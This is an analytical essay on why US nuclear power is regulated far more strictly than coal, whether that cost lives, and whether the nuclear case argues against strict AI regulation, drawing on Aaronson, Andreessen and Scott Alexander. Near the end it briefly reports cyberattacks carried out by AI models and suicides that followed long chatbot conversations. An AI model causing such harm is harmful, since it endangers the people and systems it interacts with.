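As Huber predicted, the requirement for advance approval applies to what is new, including new coal plants that use old technology. The danger of a catastrophe is not enough to produce rules like those for reactors, since chemical plants also pose that danger but don't have such rules.

The evidence from dams is more mixed. Dams can fail as disastrously as Banqiao did, and the rules for ash ponds set no limit on the overall risk. But the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large dams in the western United States, has guidelines under which it considers repairs when a dam's estimated chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC uses the same figure as its target for core damage, although a dam failure and a damaged core can have very different consequences. So older technologies can have numerical targets too, and the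 danger of a large accident probably influenced the form of the reactor rules.

The regulation of aircraft also suggests that newness doesn't explain the gap. Huber noted that the government screens aircraft but only sets standards for cars, although the two technologies appeared within about 20 years of each other. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people who have no control over the plane, which is a natural reason to check the design first.

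The radiation that reactors release in normal operation cannot cause a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe can't explain the tight limits on it. But the limits are not clear evidence of bias against new technology either. The NRC based its 1975 design guides on what good equipment could achieve, so companies could meet them without giving up on reactors. A regulator can demand low doses when they are fairly cheap to achieve, even if it doesn't believe that higher doses are especially dangerous.

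The NRC was still more cautious than the estimated harm required. Sagan and Afifi (1978), in *The Biological Basis for Standard Setting for Environmental Pollutants*, calculated that avoiding one man-rem was worth about $30, assuming 100 cancers per million man-rem and valuing a life at $300,000. Under its cost test, the NRC told designers to spend up to $1,000 to avoid the same dose. Later estimates of both the cancer risk and the value of a life are much higher, so the NRC's figure looks more reasonable now.

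Regulators made the rules for nuclear power stricter as reactors became familiar. They lowered the public dose limit from 500 millirem to 100, added design guides for radioactive releases and wrote safety goals. If people were simply wary of new things, the rules should have loosened over time. This counts against a psychological bias, but less against Huber's legal explanation, because a company still needs a licence for each new reactor, however old the technology is. Regulators also learned from accidents, and the rules for coal became stricter over the same decades. Rising expectations of safety in general would explain part of both trends.

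Radiation from a reactor and radiation from the naturally radioactive material in coal can damage cells in the same way, but only the reactor's operator needs a licence for it. Huber noted that some state laws on nuclear waste, taken literally, would ban the disposal of human waste, which is slightly radioactive. Gillette and Krier discuss a reason to treat natural hazards more leniently. People mourn the victims of a natural flood, but they resent deaths from a broken dam because somebody was responsible.

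The natural origin of coal's uranium does not explain the gap, because power companies choose to dig it up and release some of it through a chimney. A better explanation is that the uranium concentration in coal is below the level at which the NRC's licensing rules apply. In 1989, under a different law, the EPA was strict with natural radioactivity from phosphorus plants, although that industry was not new and could not cause a nuclear catastrophe.

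### Scientists could measure radiation better than smoke

Leonard Sagan and A. A. Afifi compared what researchers knew in the 1970s about radiation and coal smoke. Radiation is a single hazard that instruments measure easily and precisely. Governments had spent about a billion dollars studying its effects since the first nuclear weapons tests, and researchers had followed bomb survivors, patients and exposed workers for years. Coal smoke contains hundreds of substances, some of which react with each other in the air. A city might have only one or two monitors, which could not show how much pollution each person breathed.

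The results for coal therefore varied widely. Sagan and Afifi reported estimates for a 1,000-megawatt coal plant based on several published formulas. For men aged 50 to 69, one formula gave 29 extra deaths and another gave 0.1.

This affected how officials could set standards. For radiation, several expert bodies had agreed on cautious assumptions. They used the linear no-threshold model and assumed that a dose spread over years did as much harm as the same dose received all at once. Sagan and Afifi thought the second assumption was almost certainly wrong and probably led to a gross exaggeration of the risk. But regulators could use these assumptions to estimate the risk and set a limit.

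Officials were not sure which of coal's pollutants to limit. The 1970 clean air law emphasised sulphur dioxide because it was present in several deadly smogs. Later experiments suggested that the gas on its own was not the main cause of the deaths, and Sagan and Afifi wrote that a strategy based on sulphur alone had no valid scientific basis. The strategy turned out to be better than they thought, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air.

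Together with Huber's point about the burden of proof, this explains much of the gap. Officials must show harm before they can act against a company that is already operating, but a company that needs permission must show safety, so uncertainty helps the first and hurts the second. Poor knowledge of smoke therefore protected coal plants, while good knowledge of radiation let regulators write very precise rules for reactors. This could happen even if nobody feared reactors or was biased against them.

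The gap exists partly because investigators can easily trace radiation to a reactor, though they can't trace illness to it. An inspector can measure what a reactor releases and calculate the neighbours' dose. It took researchers decades to do the same for one coal plant in a city with many sources of smoke.

Ignorance does not fully excuse the weak rules on coal. Sagan and Afifi collected estimates of the premature deaths, including those of workers, caused each year by a 1,000-megawatt plant and its fuel. The estimates ranged from 2 to 116 for coal and from 0.11 to 1.0 for nuclear power, so even the lowest for coal was twice the highest for nuclear. Officials who read this research in 1978 could not know how many people coal was killing, but they had good reason to think it was more dangerous than nuclear power.

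### The bomb, and an agency with one job

Reactors needed federal permission from the start because of nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials and reactors under government control, and when it let private companies own reactors in 1954, it required licences. No power company had yet opened a commercial reactor, so licensing came before the public had any experience of the technology. Military research also produced much of the knowledge of radiation that regulators later used.

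Nuclear power's link with weapons is a sound reason to track uranium and plutonium, but it is irrelevant to how much xenon a power plant should vent. The link may have made people more afraid of reactors, but the surveys do not show how much of their dread comes from weapons.

The regulator's narrow job probably matters more today. People will blame the NRC if a reactor melts down, but nobody will blame it for deaths from coal smoke if it rejects a reactor and a coal plant runs instead. Gillette and Krier describe the same temptation to be too strict among officials who approve medicines, since a drug's side effects are much more visible than the patients who would have benefited from it. They expected companies to reduce this excess over time.

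They also cite the economist Roger Noll, who thought an agency with a single purpose was especially likely to come under the influence of selected interest groups. If the nuclear industry were that group, the NRC would be too lenient, as some of its critics believe it is. A narrow mission can therefore make an agency either too strict or too lenient. In either case it keeps coal out of the comparison, so Huber proposed a single Electric Power Safety Administration.

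His idea has been partly tried once, in 1989, when the EPA applied the same test to radiation from coal boilers and from nuclear fuel facilities. Neither industry had to change much. This suggests that much of the gap in the radiation rules comes from having separate agencies and statutes. The result is weaker evidence about air pollution, because the test covered only radiation.

The American legal system may also help explain the gap, since some scholars think its adversarial nature makes the country's rules stricter than Europe's. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested whether American rules are stricter, and did so more carefully than earlier research, which had mostly relied on prominent examples. The team chose 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled, then compared how strictly each side regulated them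 in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, though Europe seemed to become slightly more cautious after about 1990. So the United States does not regulate everything unusually strictly, but an average over 100 risks could still hide an unusual approach to nuclear power.

The changes of 2025 and 2026 fit Huber's explanation better than one based on fear or novelty. Huber thought Congress was strict with new risks because it barely noticed what the country lost by refusing them. In 2025 that loss was much harder to ignore, and officials had become more worried about running short of electricity. The federal government moved to loosen rules on reactors and coal plants at the same time, although coal was not a new technology and the danger of a reactor accident had not suddenly fallen.

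## Did the stricter standard cost lives by keeping coal in use?

Strict regulation of reactors probably cost lives by keeping coal in use, mainly in the decades when American coal plants had poor filters, but nobody has shown how many. The argument depends on two claims. The first is that when a reactor closes or never opens, fossil-fuel plants, especially coal plants, generate the electricity instead. Studies of closures support this well. The second is that strict safety rules are the reason the United States has so few reactors. This is much harder to show because reactors became expensive for several reasons at once.

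### What replaces a reactor that closes?

In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, shut down all five reactors at its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah plants. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost output almost exactly, with the Paradise plant in Kentucky supplying about a quarter of the replacement power. Near Paradise, the concentration of airborne particles of all sizes rose from 40–50 micrograms per cubic metre to 50–60, still below the EPA's limit of 75.

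Severnini then compared about 56,000 births in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. Relative to areas near coal plants whose output hardly changed, average birth weight near Paradise fell by 134 grams, from about 3,270 grams, and babies were born about four days earlier. Low birth weight raises the risk of health problems later in life.

The evidence that coal replaced nuclear power is stronger than the evidence about birth weight. The birth weight effect appeared near only one plant, so some other local change could have caused it. It was also at least twice as large as expected from earlier research on air pollution, and Severnini himself called its size "really, really surprising" in Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. A severe drought cut the company's hydroelectric output in the same year, giving it another reason to burn coal.

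The TVA had good reasons to stop the reactors. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review found that operators could not safely shut down the Sequoyah reactors in an accident. Whether the shutdown saved lives overall depends on how dangerous the reactors were. Replacing the roughly 22 terawatt-hours they generated each year with coal power would kill nearly 500 people a year, at the early-2000s American rate of 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. If a large release would kill 48,300 people, as in the Reactor Safety Study's worst case, the shutdown prevented more deaths than it caused only if the five reactors together had more than about a 1% chance of such a release each year. That is around 200 times the risk from five reactors that just meet the NRC's target. These reactors may well have missed the target, but Severnini did not estimate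 by how much.

Germany provides better evidence about deaths. It closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) describes how Deschenes and two colleagues trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019. The model predicted each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and transmission limits. They then used it to estimate how much each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open.

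The table shows 2017 figures from Winters's *The Unintended Consequences*, an infographic for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The first three columns are in terawatt-hours.

| Source | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 | not given |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 | 905 |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 | 155 |
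| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 | 73 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 | 9 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 | not given |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 | not given |

Coal replaced about two-thirds of the lost nuclear output, and gas and lower exports made up most of the rest. The roughly 1,140 extra deaths amount to about 21 for each terawatt-hour of nuclear power lost, and coal caused over 90% of them. The table's figures are calculated as if Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. If the closures sped up that construction, they caused fewer deaths than the table shows, but Deschenes reports that fossil fuels and imports still filled most of the gap after the team allowed for this.

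In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that the phase-out cost a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Wheatley and colleagues' estimates of accident costs support this. Even if the worst accident could cost 100 times as much as Fukushima, the expected loss from accidents would be about $450 million a year for the output Germany gave up.

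Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and switched to imported fossil fuels. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the switch raised electricity prices, so households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. Those deaths came from the cost of replacing nuclear power rather than from pollution, so they could have occurred even if the replacement had been clean.

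In the United States, gas rather than coal sometimes replaces lost nuclear power. When a large nuclear plant in California closed in 2012, gas plants in the state replaced it. In a computer model of the recent American grid, removing every reactor made coal, gas and oil plants run more and caused about 5,200 extra deaths a year from particles and ozone. American reactors generate about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so this is about 6.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, less than a third of the German figure. There were fewer extra deaths when the model included more renewable power. Removing the reactors would probably have caused more deaths when coal plants were dirtier. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council estimate that replacing the country's reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year.

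These studies show that closing a working reactor usually leads to more deaths. But the German and Japanese governments closed reactors after a disaster, and the TVA did so because its plants were in poor condition. None of them acted because of a limit on routine doses or a numerical safety goal, so the death tolls do not measure how many deaths those rules caused.

### Reactors that companies never built

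The reactors that companies never built would have generated far more electricity, but estimates of the lives they would have saved are far less reliable. The Breakthrough Institute cites an estimate by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues that nuclear power saved more than half a million American lives between 1971 and 2009, and argues that continued construction would have saved many more. Any such figure depends on what would have generated the electricity instead.

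*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) studies the worldwide slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl. The world built nearly 400 fewer plants than earlier trends implied, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. The researchers used satellite data to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, then applied a standard formula for how pollution shortens lives. By this method, the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

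Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the worldwide total literally, and the American figure, about 4 million years of life lost annually since 1986, looks much too high. If each death from pollution shortens a life by ten years, that is 400,000 deaths a year, more than nine times as many as Henneman and colleagues attributed to all American coal plants in the early 2000s. Chernobyl also came too late to explain much of the American slowdown. Apart from two recent reactors in Georgia, every American reactor now running began construction by 1978, eight years before the accident.

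The team's evidence on politics is more useful. In the first election cycle after Chernobyl, campaign donations from American fossil-fuel companies rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations. Politicians who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, which they had not been before the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more anti-nuclear speeches. So some of the opposition to reactors probably came from competitors, and better safety rules would not have removed it.

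The slowdown may also have made nuclear power less safe. With fewer new reactors, companies kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants report more incidents. The industry calculates that core damage is at least 16 times less likely in newer designs. Strict licensing can therefore increase risk if it mainly prevents companies from replacing old reactors.

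### Why American reactors became expensive

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). AI Impacts, a research group that looks for past cases in which countries gave up a valuable technology, attributes this to increasingly strict NRC rules, especially rules that changed during construction.

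Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measured how much slower licensing became. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to study each reactor's environmental effects for itself. Licensing stopped for 18 months. The average wait for a construction permit was 14 months for reactors that received one before the ruling and 33 months for those that applied afterwards. The average wait for an operating licence was 21 months before the ruling and 46 months for reactors under review at the time. But reviews had already been getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling was only part of the reason for the longer waits.

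Officials also kept revising their technical advice. In 1973 they published 36 new guides on designing and building reactors, and in 1978 they revised 30. After long hearings on emergency cooling systems, the commission applied its new standards even to reactors that already had licences. A company could therefore have to change an approved design after pouring the concrete for it.

Limits on routine radiation seem to have caused little of the delay. In a 1979 study described by Benson, the economist Linda Cohen classified the objections that opponents raised in hearings on construction permits. Objections about preventing or containing accidents added about 11 months to a review, and those about environmental studies added about six. Objections about radiation from normal operation had no statistically significant effect. Cohen blamed most of the delay on regulators' uncertainty about reactor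 safety, since opponents' procedural tactics usually failed.

The companies also made mistakes. They often started building before they had finished the design, which led to errors and rework. Plants whose final safety reports needed more amendments waited longer for their licences. Some of those amendments came from regulators' demands and others from the companies' own changes, so we can't tell from the delays who was at fault.

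Many companies also no longer needed the reactors they had ordered. They had planned for fast growth in electricity demand, and by the 1980s their forecasts were much lower. High interest rates made reactors more expensive, because a reactor's owner spends most of the money years before selling any electricity. Each dollar borrowed at 4% interest costs $1.22 to repay after five years and $1.48 after ten. At 10%, it costs $1.61 and $2.59. Slow licensing and high interest rates therefore multiplied each other's effects, and there is no single correct way to divide the resulting cost between them.

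Work on site also became less productive. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. In recent projects, productivity has been as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. But regulation can raise indirect expenses too, because it requires people to document and inspect the work, so it may have caused part of the rise in those expenses.

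### How much of the cost comes from regulation?

Estimates of how much regulation adds to the cost of nuclear power vary widely, and even the Breakthrough Institute, which wants looser rules, calls it "hard to quantify". The direct cost of compliance is fairly small. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, of about $60 million a year for the average American nuclear plant. That is around $5 per megawatt-hour, compared with $129 to $198 for electricity from a new reactor. If regulation makes new reactors unaffordable, it must do so mainly by making them slower and harder to build.

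AI Impacts estimates the effect by comparing the United States with South Korea, where reactors cost about a quarter as much to build. Construction accounts for about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. If electricity from a new American reactor costs $150 per megawatt-hour, $120 of that is for construction. At South Korean prices, the construction share would fall to $30 and the total to $60. Nuclear power would then be cheaper than most coal and could compete with gas.

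This calculation attributes the whole cost difference between the two countries to regulation, which surely overstates its effect. Wages, experienced builders and repeated use of the same design could all make South Korean reactors cheaper. Construction costs also rose after 1970 in every country in AI Impacts' comparison except South Korea, so the increase was not unique to the United States. And South Korea may have saved some money by compromising safety. A scandal over counterfeit reactor parts in 2013 helped stall its plans to expand nuclear power.

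France shows how much politics matters to building reactors. After the oil crisis of 1973, its government committed to a large fleet of reactors without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power eventually supplied about 70% of the country's electricity. French protesters had far less success than American ones, who could challenge a plant through federal hearings, courts and state governments. Benson found that reactors took about 9% longer to license where state governments intervened substantially more than average. In a comparison of power plants around the world, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) found that political decentralisation affected the economics of coal and hydroelectric plants as well as nuclear ones.

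Recent projects are also evidence that American rules aren't the only reason reactors cost so much. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs*, the expected price of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $25 billion during construction. In South Carolina, two companies abandoned a similar project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Projects in Finland and France also ran far over budget, under different regulators. Even a well-managed American reactor may not be able to compete with the country's cheap gas.

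These uncertainties greatly affect the estimated number of lives lost. AI Impacts estimates that if reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, they would have prevented around 20,000 deaths annually. This is a reasonable upper estimate for the early 2000s, but coal plants are now so much cleaner that the same switch would have prevented only about 1,600 deaths in 2020. If regulation kept a third of these reactors from being built, the number of deaths it caused was closer to 6,000 a year in the early 2000s and 500 in 2020. If those reactors would have replaced gas instead of coal, the number was lower still.

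The one-third share is only an illustration, because no study has established the real share. But the choice between nuclear and coal clearly mattered most in the 1970s and 1980s, when coal was the usual alternative to a reactor and coal plants had few pollution controls. The rules also changed fastest in those years.

### Did strict rules produce the safety record?

A strong argument for strict regulation is that nuclear power has a low death rate because its rules were strict. Looser rules might have produced more reactors and less coal smoke, but also more accidents. One bad accident could have turned the public against nuclear power altogether, as happened in Germany.

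Benson's research provides some evidence that longer licensing reviews made reactors safer. He counted the safety incidents, such as emergency shutdowns and failures of safety equipment, that each American reactor reported between 1984 and 2020. Reactors that had spent longer under review for an operating licence reported fewer incidents, even after he accounted for their age, technical features and operating conditions. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer incidents, which implies about 24% fewer for a review twice as long.

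Benson acknowledges that this does not prove the longer reviews made the reactors safer. Companies that prepared their applications more carefully may also have run their plants more carefully. And nearly all of these incidents were minor, so a 24% reduction need not mean a 24% lower chance of a meltdown. Still, the result is evidence against the view that the delays were pure waste.

Other evidence suggests that nuclear plants can cut some costs without becoming more dangerous. When many states introduced competition into their electricity markets in the late 1990s, nuclear plants became more efficient, and researchers detected no decline in safety. But the NRC's safety rules stayed in force, so this shows only that companies could save money while obeying them.

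The reply is a strong argument against abolishing accident regulation, but a weaker defence of every existing rule. The strict regulation that produced the good record includes requirements for containment buildings, which can save thousands of lives in an accident, and requirements to submit the same form twice, which save none. The reply also does little to defend tight limits on routine doses, because those limits do not prevent meltdowns.

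### How to tell useful rules from wasteful ones

The best way to settle the argument would be to estimate the cost per life saved for each requirement. For a rule that reduces the chance of a large release:

cost per death prevented = yearly cost / (reduction in yearly chance of a release × deaths per release)

Suppose a backup pump for an old reactor costs $5 million a year and reduces the chance of a large release from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. If a release would kill 48,300 people, the pump prevents about 0.5 deaths a year, at a cost of about $10 million each. That is close to the value that American agencies place on a life, so the pump is roughly worth its price. If a new design's chance of a large release is already only 1 in a million a year and the same pump halves it, each death prevented costs about $200 million, so requiring the pump there could be wasteful.

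A full calculation would also include the deaths that result if the expense keeps the reactor from running. At 6.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, the figure from the recent model of the American grid, losing a 1-gigawatt reactor for a year leads to about 50 deaths. If paying for the pump raised the chance of the reactor being out of service in a given year by even one percentage point, it would cause about as many deaths as it prevented. The NRC's cost tests leave out such deaths, and rules that the agency considers necessary for adequate protection don't have to pass a cost test.

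Researchers could learn more by comparing reactors of the same design in different countries. Companies have built the American AP1000 reactor in China and in the US state of Georgia. An itemised comparison of the costs could show how much of the difference came from safety requirements and how much from wages, management or financing. To measure the benefits, researchers could check whether near misses became less common after each plant made a required change, since meltdowns are too rare to show a trend. The main obstacle is that companies usually made many changes at once, particularly after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell which rule led to any improvement.

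## Does the nuclear case show that strict rules for AI would be a mistake?

The nuclear case shows that strict safety rules can lead to more deaths, but not that strict rules for AI would. Reactors could replace coal plants that were already killing people, and even a terrible reactor accident would do limited damage. Nobody has shown that either is true of AI. The case is a better guide to AI's everyday harms, which people can count and compare with the alternatives.

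People who think it shows more usually reason like this:

1. Fear led governments to regulate nuclear power more strictly than its dangers justified.
2. People died as a result, because fossil fuels generated the electricity instead.
3. AI arouses the same kind of fear.
4. Strict rules for AI would therefore do similar harm.

The conclusion also depends on AI resembling nuclear power in whatever made the strict rules harmful, an assumption its supporters rarely state.

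### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared AI with nuclear power in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. He wrote that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but that they made it burn more fossil fuel by adding bureaucracy and cost to nuclear power.

Some people were then calling for companies to withdraw chatbots from public use. Aaronson replied that 100 million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That is a low threshold, since 0.001% of the world's road deaths is about 12 a year. Families have since sued AI companies over several suicides that followed long conversations with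 chatbots, so AI may already be near that threshold.

Aaronson drew a modest lesson from the misplaced certainty of anti-nuclear activists, which was to distrust anyone with a detailed forecast of AI's future, whether hopeful or grim. Their example is a good reason for humility, but it applies equally to people who are certain that AI is safe.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He also blamed the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power. Under that principle, society should hold back a technology until its safety is clear.

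Andreessen accepts some rules for AI. In *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation published by his investment firm, a16z, he said governments should regulate the uses of AI but not the technology itself. For example, a drug that AI helped to design already needs the same official approval as any other drug.

By 2026 the comparison had reached newspaper opinion pages. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* attacks proposals in Congress to halt the construction of data centres until officials have studied their effects. It argues that the United States handed leadership in nuclear power to China by over-regulating reactors, and could do the same with AI. It also points out that an American halt would not stop Chinese companies.

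The point about China is serious, but it weakens the comparison with nuclear power. When China builds a reactor, Americans lose some business but are in little extra danger. If an AI system built in China could cause a worldwide disaster, American rules alone would not protect Americans. This is as much a reason for an international agreement as for weaker rules at home.

### Scott Alexander's reply

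The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in 2023. He accepted the point about nuclear power and a similar criticism of housing policy, where reviews intended to prevent harm had made homes scarce and expensive. He also agreed that new technology is a very good bet overall, because people have gained far more from gasoline, refrigerants and medicines than they have lost from inventions that went wrong.

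Alexander objected that those losses had limits. When an ordinary technology fails, people survive, learn from the failure and try something else. They can also recover from rejecting a good technology, as the United States could by building more reactors now. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Alexander compared developing a system that could do this to gambling everything you own on a single bet, which is unwise even when the odds are excellent.

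He based this on the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956:

share of your money to bet = p − (1 − p) / b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar if you win. Suppose a casino offers you a bet on a fair coin. You lose your stake on tails and make a profit of twice your stake on heads. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 0.25, which means betting a quarter of your money each time. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $1,000 and plays ten rounds.

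| Share bet each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter (Kelly) | $3,247 | $1,802 | 0 |
| All of it | $57,665 | $0 | 1,023 in 1,024 |

Betting everything gives a much higher average, but only because of a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending up with $59 million. In every other case the gambler loses everything. Alexander worries that a civilisation that keeps accepting such bets will eventually lose one, however good each bet looked.

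### Does the Kelly argument work?

The main objection is that Kelly's rule assumes a particular way of valuing money. It maximises the average logarithm of your wealth, which treats every doubling as equally valuable and losing everything as infinitely bad. If each extra dollar were worth as much to you as the last, you should bet everything in the example, because only your average wealth would matter.

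Treating ruin as infinitely bad is reasonable for a gambler who wants to keep playing, but it is hard to apply to human survival. If extinction were infinitely bad, no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, and almost nobody believes that. Aaronson, for example, wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions.

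Alexander's conclusion does not depend on such an extreme assumption, however. Even if every life counts equally and extinction gets no extra weight, a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have lived later. AI would have to do enormous good to make up for that.

The two men may also disagree more about probabilities than about values. Later in 2023, Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. That is ten times the highest risk Aaronson said he might accept, so if Aaronson believed Alexander's estimate, he should oppose the bet too.

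Some of Alexander's readers objected that AI research is many bets rather than one. A chess program, an image generator and a chatbot are separate projects, and Kelly's rule permits bigger bets as earlier ones succeed. On this view, society should build AI in steps and slow down if something goes wrong. That is sensible unless one of the steps produces a system whose first serious failure people can't survive.

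Others replied that refusing to develop AI is also a gamble, because AI might help prevent a pandemic or some other disaster. The strength of this reply depends on how badly things would go without AI.

### How bad is it to go without a technology?

Alexander estimated that a future without AI would have more than a 50% chance of mass death or severe decline within 100 years, as quoted in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 AI Impacts essay by Jeffrey Heninger. He added that this did not oblige him to support faster development, since short, carefully designed pauses could make AI safer without much risk of social collapse.

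Heninger thinks the 50% figure is far too high, and he uses nuclear power to show why. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power instead stayed at about 20%, and no American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. Other industries kept growing, although someone who heard in 1978 that this would happen might have expected a war or an economic collapse to be the cause. Heninger accepts that the rules probably slowed the economy, but he sees no catastrophe in those 45 years.

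In a reply to Andreessen, the economist John Quiggin (2023) gave another reason to think that losses like this are limited. He pointed out that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its nuclear reactors. People who go without one technology often find another. But the loss can still be very large, because solar power became cheap too late for the people who died from coal smoke in the 1970s and 1980s.

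AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses nuclear power alongside two other technologies that people held back despite their apparent value.

| Technology | Estimated value of using it | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to research |
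| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans and expensive regulation |
| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives | Ethical objections, enforced by review boards |

These cases support part of the argument against strict AI rules, because they show that societies sometimes give up large benefits. AI Impacts also sees no reason to think that an AI regulator would avoid the NRC's problem of being blamed more for bad approvals than for bad refusals.

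The restrictions also tend to last. Nuclear power was becoming cheaper with experience until about 1970. Then companies built fewer plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely and had less reason to build more. A limit on AI that was meant to be temporary could have a similar effect if it broke up research teams or stopped developers from learning how their systems behave in use.

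But AI companies have a stronger reason to resist such limits than most supporters of nuclear power did. Much of the benefit of replacing coal went to people who breathed cleaner air, and power companies couldn't charge them for it. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI. If they do, they will have more to lose from excessive rules and more money to fight them, which would make over-regulation less likely.

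### Which deaths would AI prevent, and how soon?

Strict nuclear rules probably led to American deaths, though regulation was only one reason companies stopped building reactors. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) points out that after interest in nuclear power revived in the 2000s, American companies obtained licences for 14 reactors but built only two, with heavy support from government loans. A company with a licence could still decide that a reactor wasn't worth building.

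The deaths also depended on weak rules for coal. If officials had required good filters and scrubbers in the 1970s, far fewer people would have died for each reactor that companies failed to build. People who cite this history only as a warning against strict rules leave out the deadly failure to regulate coal.

From the day it opens, a reactor can start to replace coal power, whose smoke is known to kill people. AI has no single comparable source of harm to replace. Andreessen names several causes of death that AI might reduce, but he does not estimate how many lives it would save or when.

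Life-saving uses of AI could be delayed for a long time whatever the rules on AI. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, and a self-driving car has to be proven on real roads. Andreessen himself worries that the licensing of doctors and other existing rules will keep AI out of medicine. If he is right, removing a safety rule for the most advanced AI models might save few lives, because the rules on medicine would still cause the delay. A narrow rule, such as a limit on the most powerful general-purpose models, also need not affect programs that read X-rays or steer cars.

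We can still ask how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. Suppose a strict rule delayed by one year an AI system that would prevent all of those deaths:

break-even cut in extinction risk = 1.2 million / 8 billion = 0.015%

If the rule reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points, it would save more lives on average than it lost. Even if the AI system would have prevented every death worldwide, about 60 million a year, the break-even reduction would be only 0.75 percentage points.

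The calculation favors strict rules in one respect, because it assumes that the rule reduces the risk. If a requirement produces only paperwork, even a short delay is a loss with no benefit. Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI leads to deaths may therefore be correct, but it leaves out the deaths that a rule might prevent.

### Is it the same fear?

AI and nuclear power both worry people partly because they might kill many people at once. But experts have generally considered nuclear power safer than the public has, whereas some of the strongest warnings about AI come from the people building it.

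In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay calling on companies to control how fast they improve their models. He cited recent cyberattacks by AI models, according to *Hit the Brakes* (Conley, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other critics said that Congress, not technology billionaires, should lead. Aaronson had noticed similar attitudes in 2023 among his colleagues at OpenAI, who disagreed with people who wanted to shut AI down, though none of them called the idea silly.

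A company can have selfish reasons for such warnings, since the warnings make its products sound powerful and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. Still, a fear is harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology when the head of a leading developer shares it.

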